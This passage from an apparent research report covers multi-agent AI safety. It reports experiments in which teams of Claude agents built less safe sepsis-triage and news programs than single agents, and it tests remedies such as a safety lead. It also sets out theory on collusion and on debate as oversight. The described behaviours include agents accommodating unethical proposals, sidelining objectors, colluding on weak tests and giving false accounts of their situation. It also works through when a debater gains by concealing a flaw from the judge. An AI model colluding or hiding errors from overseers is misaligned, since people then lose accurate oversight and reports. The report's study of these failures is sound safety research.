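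Srinivasan and colleagues then ran a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups is associated with differences in some intermediate behaviour. They first estimated the single agent's average lead over the basic team, allowing for differences among the five models, and then added the three behaviours to the calculation one at a time. If single agents score higher because they test and fix their programs, their lead should be smaller among runs with the same record of testing and fixing.

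| What the comparison allows for | Single agent's lead on sepsis |
|---|---|
| Model only | 24.1 points |
| Model and testing | 18.4 points |
| Model, testing and discovery | 16.8 points |
| Model, testing, discovery and fixing | 3.9 points |

The behaviours account for 84% of the lead, or (24.1 − 3.9)/24.1, and the rest is too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the reduction comes in the last row, where the comparison adjusts for attempts to fix the harm.

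With $T$, $D$ and $F$ equal to 1 if any agent tested, discovered harm or attempted a fix, and 0 otherwise, the three behaviours contribute

$$9.6\,T - 17.6\,D + 35.8\,F$$

points to the predicted safety score. The negative number for discovery does not mean that looking for harm is a bad idea. Agents can discover harm only if the program causes some, so these programs tend to be worse to begin with. A run in which agents tested, found harm and tried to fix it scored 27.8 points higher on this estimate than a run in which nobody tested. If they found harm and nobody tried to fix it, the score was 8 points lower.

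The 84% is not a causal estimate, as Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge. They randomly assigned runs to single agents or teams, but they did not assign testing or fixing. An agent that repairs a program may also have written a better one in the first place. The annotator was also given each run's final score, which might have influenced its annotations despite an instruction not to reason backwards. The 84% is also an average, and the share varies. For Opus 4.7, the behaviours account for 56% of the lead, which leaves about 16 of its 36 points unexplained.

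On the news task, the explanation mostly fails. The same calculation reduced the single agent's lead only from 12.4 points to 10.4, a 16% fall that was not statistically significant. Agents in basic teams discovered harm in an average of 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task. With Mythos Preview, no basic team discovered any harm, yet the single agent's lead was the smallest of the five.

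The designs that Shen and colleagues counted suggest that lost information could be a cause, as well as neglected responsibility. If a coder is assigned a module for scoring articles but given no reason to add safeguards, it will probably leave them out, and the program will recommend more misinformation whether or not anyone tests it later. Srinivasan and colleagues did not measure how much this lost information contributed.

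### Remedies that closed the gap

Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the team worked. In one arrangement, all nine agents shared a group chat, which the manager opened with a summary of who was doing what. In others, a coder could finish only after a reviewer had approved its module. The reviewer could be a separate agent, another coder or the manager, and some reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

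Two further arrangements dealt with safety directly. In the *safety document* arrangement, the manager wrote down the whole system's safety requirements before dividing the work, and every coder received a copy. In the *safety lead* arrangement, the manager made one of the eight coders responsible for the safety of the finished program and let it change any file. The table shows the gain over the basic team in percentage points, averaged across the five models.

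| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Combining the lead and the document was the most reliable remedy. On sepsis, it brought every model's team into the range of the single agents, including those given two extra sentences about their responsibility for safety. Including those agents matters because the lead and the document also remind the team about safety, and that reminder alone might otherwise explain the gain. On news, the combination brought teams within a few points of the single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind.

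Review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems across the whole system. On sepsis, it was not enough to tell every coder that it was personally responsible for the system's safety and should fix any problem it saw in any module. Requiring coders to report concerns to the manager was no better.

So the same duty worked when one coder had it and failed when all eight did, as diffusion of responsibility would predict. There may also be a practical reason, since a coder that finishes its module early has no complete program to test, whereas the lead is responsible for the finished program. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

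The lead and the document seem to work differently. Testing, discovery and fixing account for 76% of the lead's gain on sepsis but 6% of the document's. Teams with the document did not test more often, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious within their own modules.

The effects differed widely among models, which the averages don't show. The group chat raised the safety score of Mythos teams on sepsis by 54 points, nearly closing their gap, but Opus 4.6 teams scored 3 points lower with it. The lead alone made almost no difference to Opus 4.1 teams on sepsis and lowered their score on news by about 6 points. Anyone using these remedies would have to test them on their own model and task.

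Srinivasan and colleagues also returned to the ten consulting jobs, with teams of eleven or twelve agents. Some teams had an ethics lead, the counterpart of the safety lead, who was outside the usual chain of command and had authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, teams with an ethics lead scored higher on ethics than the single agent, and teams that also had a safety document scored highest. Without any remedy, Opus 4.7 had some gaps between teams and the single agent, and the other three models had smaller ones.

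The safety lead oversees other agents' work, like the feedback agent that learned to advise a chat model through joint safety training. But the safety lead's behaviour comes from an instruction, so a developer can add one without training anything. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) gives another reason to think that teams don't have to do worse. It describes a hierarchy of agents built for safety in healthcare, which outperformed single agents and other teams on four of five safety benchmarks, by up to 8.2%. Removing its lower tiers reduced safety the most.

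### The single agent as a standard

Both studies treat the single agent's behaviour as the target. This avoids having to decide the right balance between lives and costs, but the single agent may not have found that balance. With Opus 4.5, most single agents in the first study's sepsis task used a simple prompt that tended to treat every patient. Their programs missed almost nobody and largely ignored the budget. The teams' programs treated patients more selectively and scored between 0.8 and 0.97 for safety. A hospital with few beds might reasonably want something in between. The single-vs-team gap shows that a team departs from the single model, but whether it also departs from $U$, what the responsible people want, depends on the hospital.

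The standard set by single agents also differs between models. By the earlier calculation, single Mythos agents caught at most about 75% of sepsis cases, so a Mythos team could match that standard and still miss about a quarter of the patients.

Every task forces a trade-off, which makes differences between teams and single agents easy to see, but most work does not require a choice like the one between saving patients and staying within budget. Srinivasan and colleagues also chose tasks on which the earlier study had found a gap. Their results are useful for studying causes and remedies, but not for estimating how often teams of aligned models cause harm in ordinary use.

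The programming tasks are scored by running the code, so model grading matters less for them than for the consulting jobs. In the second study, Sonnet 4.6 graded the proposals, and its scores correlated at 0.95 with those of a smaller Claude model. However, two Claude models may make the same grading errors, and this study had no human raters.

The analysis also leaves out runs that produced no proposal. Under instructions that put business first, these made up as many as 124 of 150 runs for single Sonnet 4.6 agents. If many of them were refusals, the analysis omits the single agent's most ethical behaviour and understates the gap between single agents and teams. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, counted refusals in their main result, which raised the single agent's score.

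Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models because their software relied on Anthropic's tools. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) provides some evidence about other developers' models, though on a different question. Shehata and Li told models that simulated colleagues had endorsed an answer that was in fact wrong, and measured how often the models still answered correctly. With two such colleagues, GPT-5.4's accuracy on a set of questions for AI assistants fell from 100% to 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave in to the colleagues. The study measured something closer to conformity than to neglect of a duty, and it involved no real team, but it suggests that results for Claude may not carry over to other models.

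Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes an informal experiment with results similar to those of the Anthropic studies. A team of agents gradually began giving false accounts of its own situation, while a single agent given the same scenario did not. The author attributes this to agents not going beyond their job descriptions. A blog post about one scenario is weak evidence, but it comes from outside the group that produced the other two studies.

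### Too little cooperation or too narrow a goal

Srinivasan and colleagues describe their teams as cooperative because the agents shared a goal and none had an adversarial role. This report's stricter definition also requires agents to put the global objective ahead of conflicting local ones, and it is less clear that the sepsis teams did this.

A coder assigned to one module gains nothing when a patient dies. But if it treats staying within its task as part of doing the job well, repairing another agent's module counts against its local objective, even though the repair raises the team's safety score. In that case, a coder that sees the missed patients and leaves the module alone is failing to cooperate. Such restraint can make a team less safe, although Srinivasan and colleagues point out that it is often sensible, since an agent that exceeds its instructions can itself be dangerous.

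In the consulting teams, the agents who carried on with the bank's proposal cooperated well on the client's profits. They shared information, built on one another's ideas and avoided colleagues who slowed them down. If they had cooperated even better on that goal, they might have dropped the objectors sooner. The news program that put misinformation first was instead a failure of coordination, because the agents who wrote it had no evident conflict but their work did not fit together.

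The results of the remedies suggest that lack of communication was not the teams' main problem. Three models had large gaps on sepsis, and the group chat came close to closing the gap only for Mythos Preview. The safety lead worked more often on that task. It changes one agent's goal by putting back into a single local objective the part of the global objective that the manager had divided among eight coders or left out. This differs from the claim Woodside and Hendrycks made in 2022, which relied on agents getting better at pursuing a divided objective together.

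Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that a team needs both awareness of the safety goal and the authority to act on it. The safety document made agents aware of the goal but gave them no new authority. On the sepsis task, where agents often saw harm and had to decide whether it was theirs to fix, the document helped much less than the lead. On the news task, where they seldom noticed harm, it helped more than the lead.

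## Sub-agents that cooperate on a goal people do not share

The consulting team that wrote the bank's lending plan worked together smoothly, but the plan would have harmed poorer borrowers. Such teamwork helps people only to the extent that the team's goal matches theirs. Sourbut and colleagues measured that match separately from the quality of the teamwork, using games in which several people (the principals) each have an agent acting for them.

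### Two cars and two passengers

In the second half of their example of two self-driving cars, the cars' scores depend on speed and comfort, but the passengers have preferences of their own. The table gives both sets of scores, with the first car or passenger listed first. $G$ is the cars' average score and $U$ is the passengers'.

| First car | Second car | Cars' scores | $G$ | Passengers' scores | $U$ |
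|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Motorway | 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| Motorway | Beach road | 6, 2 | 4 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Beach road | Motorway | 2, 6 | 4 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| Beach road | Beach road | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

When the cars are selfish, both take the motorway and the passengers average 2.5. If the cars cooperate and use different roads, the passengers average either 3 or 5, depending on which car takes the beach road. The cars' shared goal, $G$, is 4 either way, so it gives them no reason to choose the arrangement that is better for the passengers.

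Sourbut and colleagues describe such a game with four measures, each between 0 and 1:

- *Individual alignment* is how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are exactly opposite.
- *Individual capability* is how close an agent comes to the best reply it could make to the other agents' actions.
- *Collective alignment* is how similar the agents' preferences are to one another.
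- *Collective capability* is how far the agents get from their worst equilibrium towards the best average score they could reach together.

Comparing preferences takes some care, because doubling every score or adding 5 to each leaves the preferences unchanged. They therefore subtract the average from each set of scores and divide by the set's overall size. If $v_i$ and $\hat v_i$ are the rescaled scores of agent $i$ and its principal, the agent's individual alignment is

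$$\mathrm{IA}_i = 1 - \tfrac12\lVert \hat v_i - v_i\rVert.$$

The first car's scores minus their average are 0.25, 3.25, −0.75 and −2.75, and its passenger's are −1, 0, 1 and 0. If "size" means the square root of the sum of squares, as in the experiments by Sourbut and colleagues, the distance after rescaling is about 1.53 and the car's alignment is 0.24. The second car's alignment is 0.90, because its passenger, like the car, does best alone on the motorway. The cars' collective alignment with each other is 0.35. Their collective capability is 0 if both take the motorway and 1 if they split up.

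The main theorem uses these measures to limit the principals' loss, meaning the difference between the best average they could have had, $U^*$, and the one they get:

$$U^* - U \le \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m_i(1-\mathrm{IA}_i) + r\big[(G_0-G_\varepsilon)+(1-\mathrm{CC})(G^*-G_0)\big] + R.$$

The first term is the possible loss from agents having the wrong goals. Here $n$ is the number of agents, $\hat m_i$ is the size of principal $i$'s scores, and $K$ is a constant that equals 1 for the measure of size used above. The second term is the possible loss from poor play. $G^*$ is the best average the agents could reach, $G_0$ is their average in the worst equilibrium, and $G_\varepsilon$ is the worst they could do given their individual mistakes. CC is their collective capability, and $r$ converts the agents' points into the principals'. The remainder $R$ covers differences in how much weight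 each person gets, and is zero if the same conversion rate fits every agent and principal.

When both cars take the motorway, the first term is about 3.0 and the others add 1.3, so the theorem limits the loss to 4.3. The passengers actually lose 2.5, so the limit is loose. If the cars then cooperate by sending the second car to the beach, the passengers still lose 2. The limit stays at 4.3, because $R$ grows by as much as the second term shrinks.

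Cooperation helped on average in simulations. Sourbut and colleagues generated 25 random games for each setting, varying one measure at a time and holding the others at 0.9. The principals did better on average as each measure rose, and the researchers judged alignment more important than capability in these small games. This supports the 2022 claim for agents that already want nearly what their principals want.

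### When better cooperation makes people worse off

Cooperation between the cars can also make the passengers worse off. Suppose the passengers are a family travelling in two cars. Each passenger scores 5 if both cars take the same road and 1 if they separate, while the cars' own scores stay as they were. Without cooperation, both cars take the motorway, so $G$ is 3 and $U$, the family's average score, is 5. If the cars cooperate, they split up, which raises $G$ to 4 but lowers $U$ to 1.

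Each car's individual alignment in this version is only 0.11. At an alignment of 0, every agent wants the exact opposite of what its principal wants. If the same conversion rate $r$ applies to all the pairs, $U$ then equals a constant minus $rG$, so every gain the agents make by cooperating is a loss for the people.

Even perfect individual alignment does not rule out such harm. Suppose each car ranks the possible journeys exactly as its passenger does, but the first car multiplies its passenger's scores by ten. The cars now have a chance to change their plans:

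| | Passengers' scores | $U$ | Cars' scores | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old plan | 2, 6 | 4 | 20, 6 | 13 |
| New plan | 3, 2 | 2.5 | 30, 2 | 16 |

Cars that cooperate to raise $G$ adopt the new plan, although the second passenger loses four times as much as the first gains, because the sum gives the first passenger too much weight. The same problem arose with the euro learner that counted in cents. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly aligned, perfectly capable agents reach an outcome in which no principal could gain without another losing. The agents must also weight the principals correctly to guarantee them the best average outcome.

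These harms may be hard to foresee from the agents' past behaviour. Sourbut and colleagues found capability much harder to estimate from limited observations than alignment, because agents with fixed abilities may never produce the better or worse outcomes an observer needs for comparison. Their solution was to observe the agents both alone and together. A developer who had tested each sub-agent only by itself would not have measured what the group could do.

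### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures among advanced AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but their actions do not fit together, as when a tester checks last week's version of the code. In conflict, agents' different goals prevent them from cooperating, as when both cars take the motorway. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, as when the coder and the tester settle on weak tests.

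Better cooperation can resolve a conflict, but it also makes collusion more effective. The cars that separated the family are an example. They acted without secrecy or bad intent, but they worked together against their passengers' interests, which is enough to count as collusion under the definition used here.

Woodside and Hendrycks list the objection that cooperation is too close to collusion. They also answer it, though as advice about side effects rather than as a direct reply. They recommend avoiding methods whose counterparts would help agents collude. A disposition to help strangers supports cooperation and passes this test, because its counterpart, a disposition to harm strangers, does little to help a conspiracy. They add that cooperation can include a large group that newcomers can easily join, while collusion depends on a specific group and often on secrecy and lies. Training models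 to be honest should therefore discourage collusion.

### Whether open dispositions prevent collusion

A small example supports part of the answer. Suppose two sub-agents can take a joint action that earns each of them 2 points and costs outsiders 5. If a sub-agent gives its partner's points a weight of $v$ and the outsiders' points a weight of $w$, the action is worth

$$2 + 2v - 5w$$

to it. Training that makes the sub-agents care only about each other raises $v$ and leaves $w$ at 0. The value of the action then rises from 2 to as much as 4, so this kind of cooperation encourages collusion. If the sub-agents instead care equally about everyone, $v = w$ and the value is $2 - 3v$. They will refuse once $v$ is above two thirds.

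The main difficulty is getting sub-agents to consider people outside the team, since they exchange messages mostly with one another and the people who might be harmed are usually not included. A model trained to be helpful could learn to help whoever makes a request, and within a team that is usually another sub-agent. Something like this happened in the consulting teams, where agents accommodated one another's unethical proposals. A sub-agent may also have too little information to recognise the harm. The coder assigned a single module of the sepsis program might give great weight to patients' welfare but have no information that the finished program would send them home.

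When $w$ is high enough to stop the collusion, the sub-agents are acting on something closer to $U$ than to their team's original goal. In that case, Woodside and Hendrycks have described a good way to align each sub-agent with people, but they have not given a reason to expect that cooperation on an arbitrary $G$ will be safe.

Honesty has a similar limit. Woodside and Hendrycks describe an honest model as one that outputs only what it believes to be true. The coder and the tester could meet that standard while correctly reporting that the program passes 100% of its tests. They would need to lie only if someone asked whether the tests were demanding. Honesty makes collusion easier to uncover, but only if someone asks the right question and the sub-agent knows the answer. Woodside and Hendrycks also list the worry that selecting for powerful, honest models could favour models that seek power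 without knowing it.

Openness can help agents collude. Hammond and colleagues include algorithmic collusion in the German petrol market among their case studies, and a simplified market shows why secrecy may be unnecessary. Suppose two petrol stations each earn €1,000 a day at a high price and €700 a day at a low one. A station that cuts its price alone earns €1,600 a day until the other follows. If that takes 30 days, the first station gains €18,000 from the cut. If the other station's software detects the new price and matches it within an hour, the first station gains only €25 and then earns €300 a day less than it did at the high price. Both stations therefore do better by keeping the price high. Drivers pay more because the prices are easy to see, even though the stations have told no lies and exchanged no private messages.

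The argument about secrecy is therefore much more convincing for openness towards the people in charge than for openness among the agents. A developer who reads the messages between a coder and a tester may catch an agreement to weaken the tests. But letting the coder and the tester see more of each other's work could make the agreement easier to keep.

### Debate as useful conflict

Some designs for overseeing AI avoid this problem by setting models against each other. In *debate*, two models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who may know less than either of them picks a winner. The hope is that a model defending a false answer will face an opponent with the ability and incentive to expose the error.

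Suppose the winner scores 1 and the loser −1. The first debater defends a false answer, and the second has noticed the flaw. If the second debater keeps quiet, it loses and scores −1. If it points out the flaw and the judge understands the point 80% of the time, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so it should speak up. The two scores always add up to 0, so the debaters have nothing to gain jointly by making a deal, and their collective alignment is 0 on the scale that Sourbut and colleagues use.

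The incentive weakens if the debaters share some other goal. Let both gain $b$ points if the judge accepts the false answer. Keeping quiet is now worth $b-1$ to the second debater. If the judge understands the flaw with probability $p$, pointing it out is worth

$$p + (1-p)(b-1).$$

The second debater gains $p(2-b)$ by speaking rather than keeping quiet. It therefore exposes the flaw if $b$ is below 2, the difference in payoff between winning and losing, and conceals it if $b$ is higher. A better judge raises $p$ but does not change this threshold, so speaking becomes more attractive only if $b$ is already below 2.

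The distinction between a reward and a local objective matters for debate because a developer can make the rewards exactly opposed, but two copies of one model may have learned the same goal before the debate began. If they value that goal more than winning, neither will raise an important point that would hinder it, even though the judge sees them competing. Using models from different developers might make a shared goal less likely, although similar training could still produce one.

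Debate relies on some internal misalignment. If the global objective is a correct verdict, the debater with the false answer raises its own score by making that verdict less likely. Making this debater more cooperative could help if it then admitted the error. But cooperation could also stop the debaters from checking each other if both learned to work together to get an answer accepted quickly.

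Conflict is useful only if errors are easier to expose than to conceal. A debate does harm if a judge who would choose correctly 70% of the time without help does so only 60% of the time after hearing two skilled debaters. The rewards also have to favour useful opposition. The tester that earned credit for every fault it reported was in conflict with the coder, but its trivial reports did not improve the program. A judge could give credit only for serious faults, if the judge could identify them.

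Reviewers on the programming teams created little useful conflict. They generally ran the existing tests and approved the work, and telling them to look for safety problems did not reliably help. They had no separate stake in finding errors. Giving them such a stake might work better, but the experiments did not test this.

### When a group acts as one agent

Sub-agents that cooperate closely enough may behave like a single agent with its own objective, which may differ from every member's. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a way to tell when this has happened. Its basic criterion is that a group is a collective agent if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts what it does.

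To make this precise, they compare a detailed model that includes every member with a simple one that treats the group as a single decision-maker. The simple model has to stay accurate when someone changes part of the system, such as a member's preferences. Let $V$ be the outcomes in the detailed model and $V^*$ the outcomes in the simple one. A function $\tau$ translates the outcomes, and another function $\omega$ translates each change $y$. The requirement is roughly

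$$P_{\text{detailed}}\big(\tau(V)\,;\,y\big)=P_{\text{simple}}\big(V^*\,;\,\omega(y)\big)$$

for every change that $\omega$ covers. In words, changing the members and then summarising the result must give the same prediction as making the corresponding change to the group. The decision-maker in the simple model must also be rational, which usually means that it picks the policy with the highest expected value of some utility function, whatever the circumstances.

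Anything can pass the last part of the test if its utility function is constant, because every action is then equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy changes in some circumstances. They prove that, under certain conditions, a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if its members' policies never respond to anything.

One example is an *actor-critic* program, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic estimates how much reward each action would bring and is scored only on the accuracy of those estimates. The actor chooses the action with the highest estimate. Neither part has the reward itself as its objective.

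Suppose action A brings a reward of 2 and action B brings 5. If the critic's estimates are accurate, the actor chooses B. If the reward for A then rises to 6, the critic revises its estimate and the actor switches to A. Someone who knew nothing about the two parts could have predicted both choices by assuming that the program maximises reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this description holds for a version of the program that makes one decision. The result depends on the critic being accurate about both actions. If the critic wrongly rated A at 1 and the actor never tried A, the program would stay with B.

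The example matters for safety because inspecting the parts separately can miss what the whole program will do. The program's rewards depend on the state of the world its actions bring about, so the program as a whole has an incentive to influence that state. But an existing method for finding incentives, designed for single agents, suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has this incentive. If the program is rewarded for its users' reported satisfaction, for instance, it could have an incentive to manipulate the users, even though the critic only makes forecasts and the actor only follows those forecasts.

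A group can also resemble a single agent more or less closely. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country voted on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared these predictions with a baseline that always predicted the original levels.

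| How the countries voted | Error, country as one agent | Error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Voters pay for their effect on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The citizens' preferences came from the same kind of formula in all three cases, so the voting rule largely determined whether a country behaved like an agent. The most predictable countries used a rule related to the difference reward. Both make each participant's payoff reflect its effect on everyone else. When a random citizen decided, treating the country as one agent gave worse predictions than assuming that nothing had changed.

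Good predictions do not imply good outcomes for people. A country could consistently pursue a level of pollution that harms its neighbours, and the model would still predict it accurately. If a team of AI agents passed the test, a developer would learn that the team as a whole has a goal that can be studied, in addition to its members' goals.

Jørgensen and colleagues designed the voting simulation as a proof of concept, and they discuss teams of language models only as a possible application. A first test could vary the price of treatment and the number of available beds for the sepsis teams. If the finished programs changed as though a single agent were consistently trading off lives against costs, it would make sense to ask whether the hospital accepts that trade-off. If they changed erratically, the team would have no stable goal of that kind to correct, and the developer would have to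 look for the fault in how the agents divided and combined their work.
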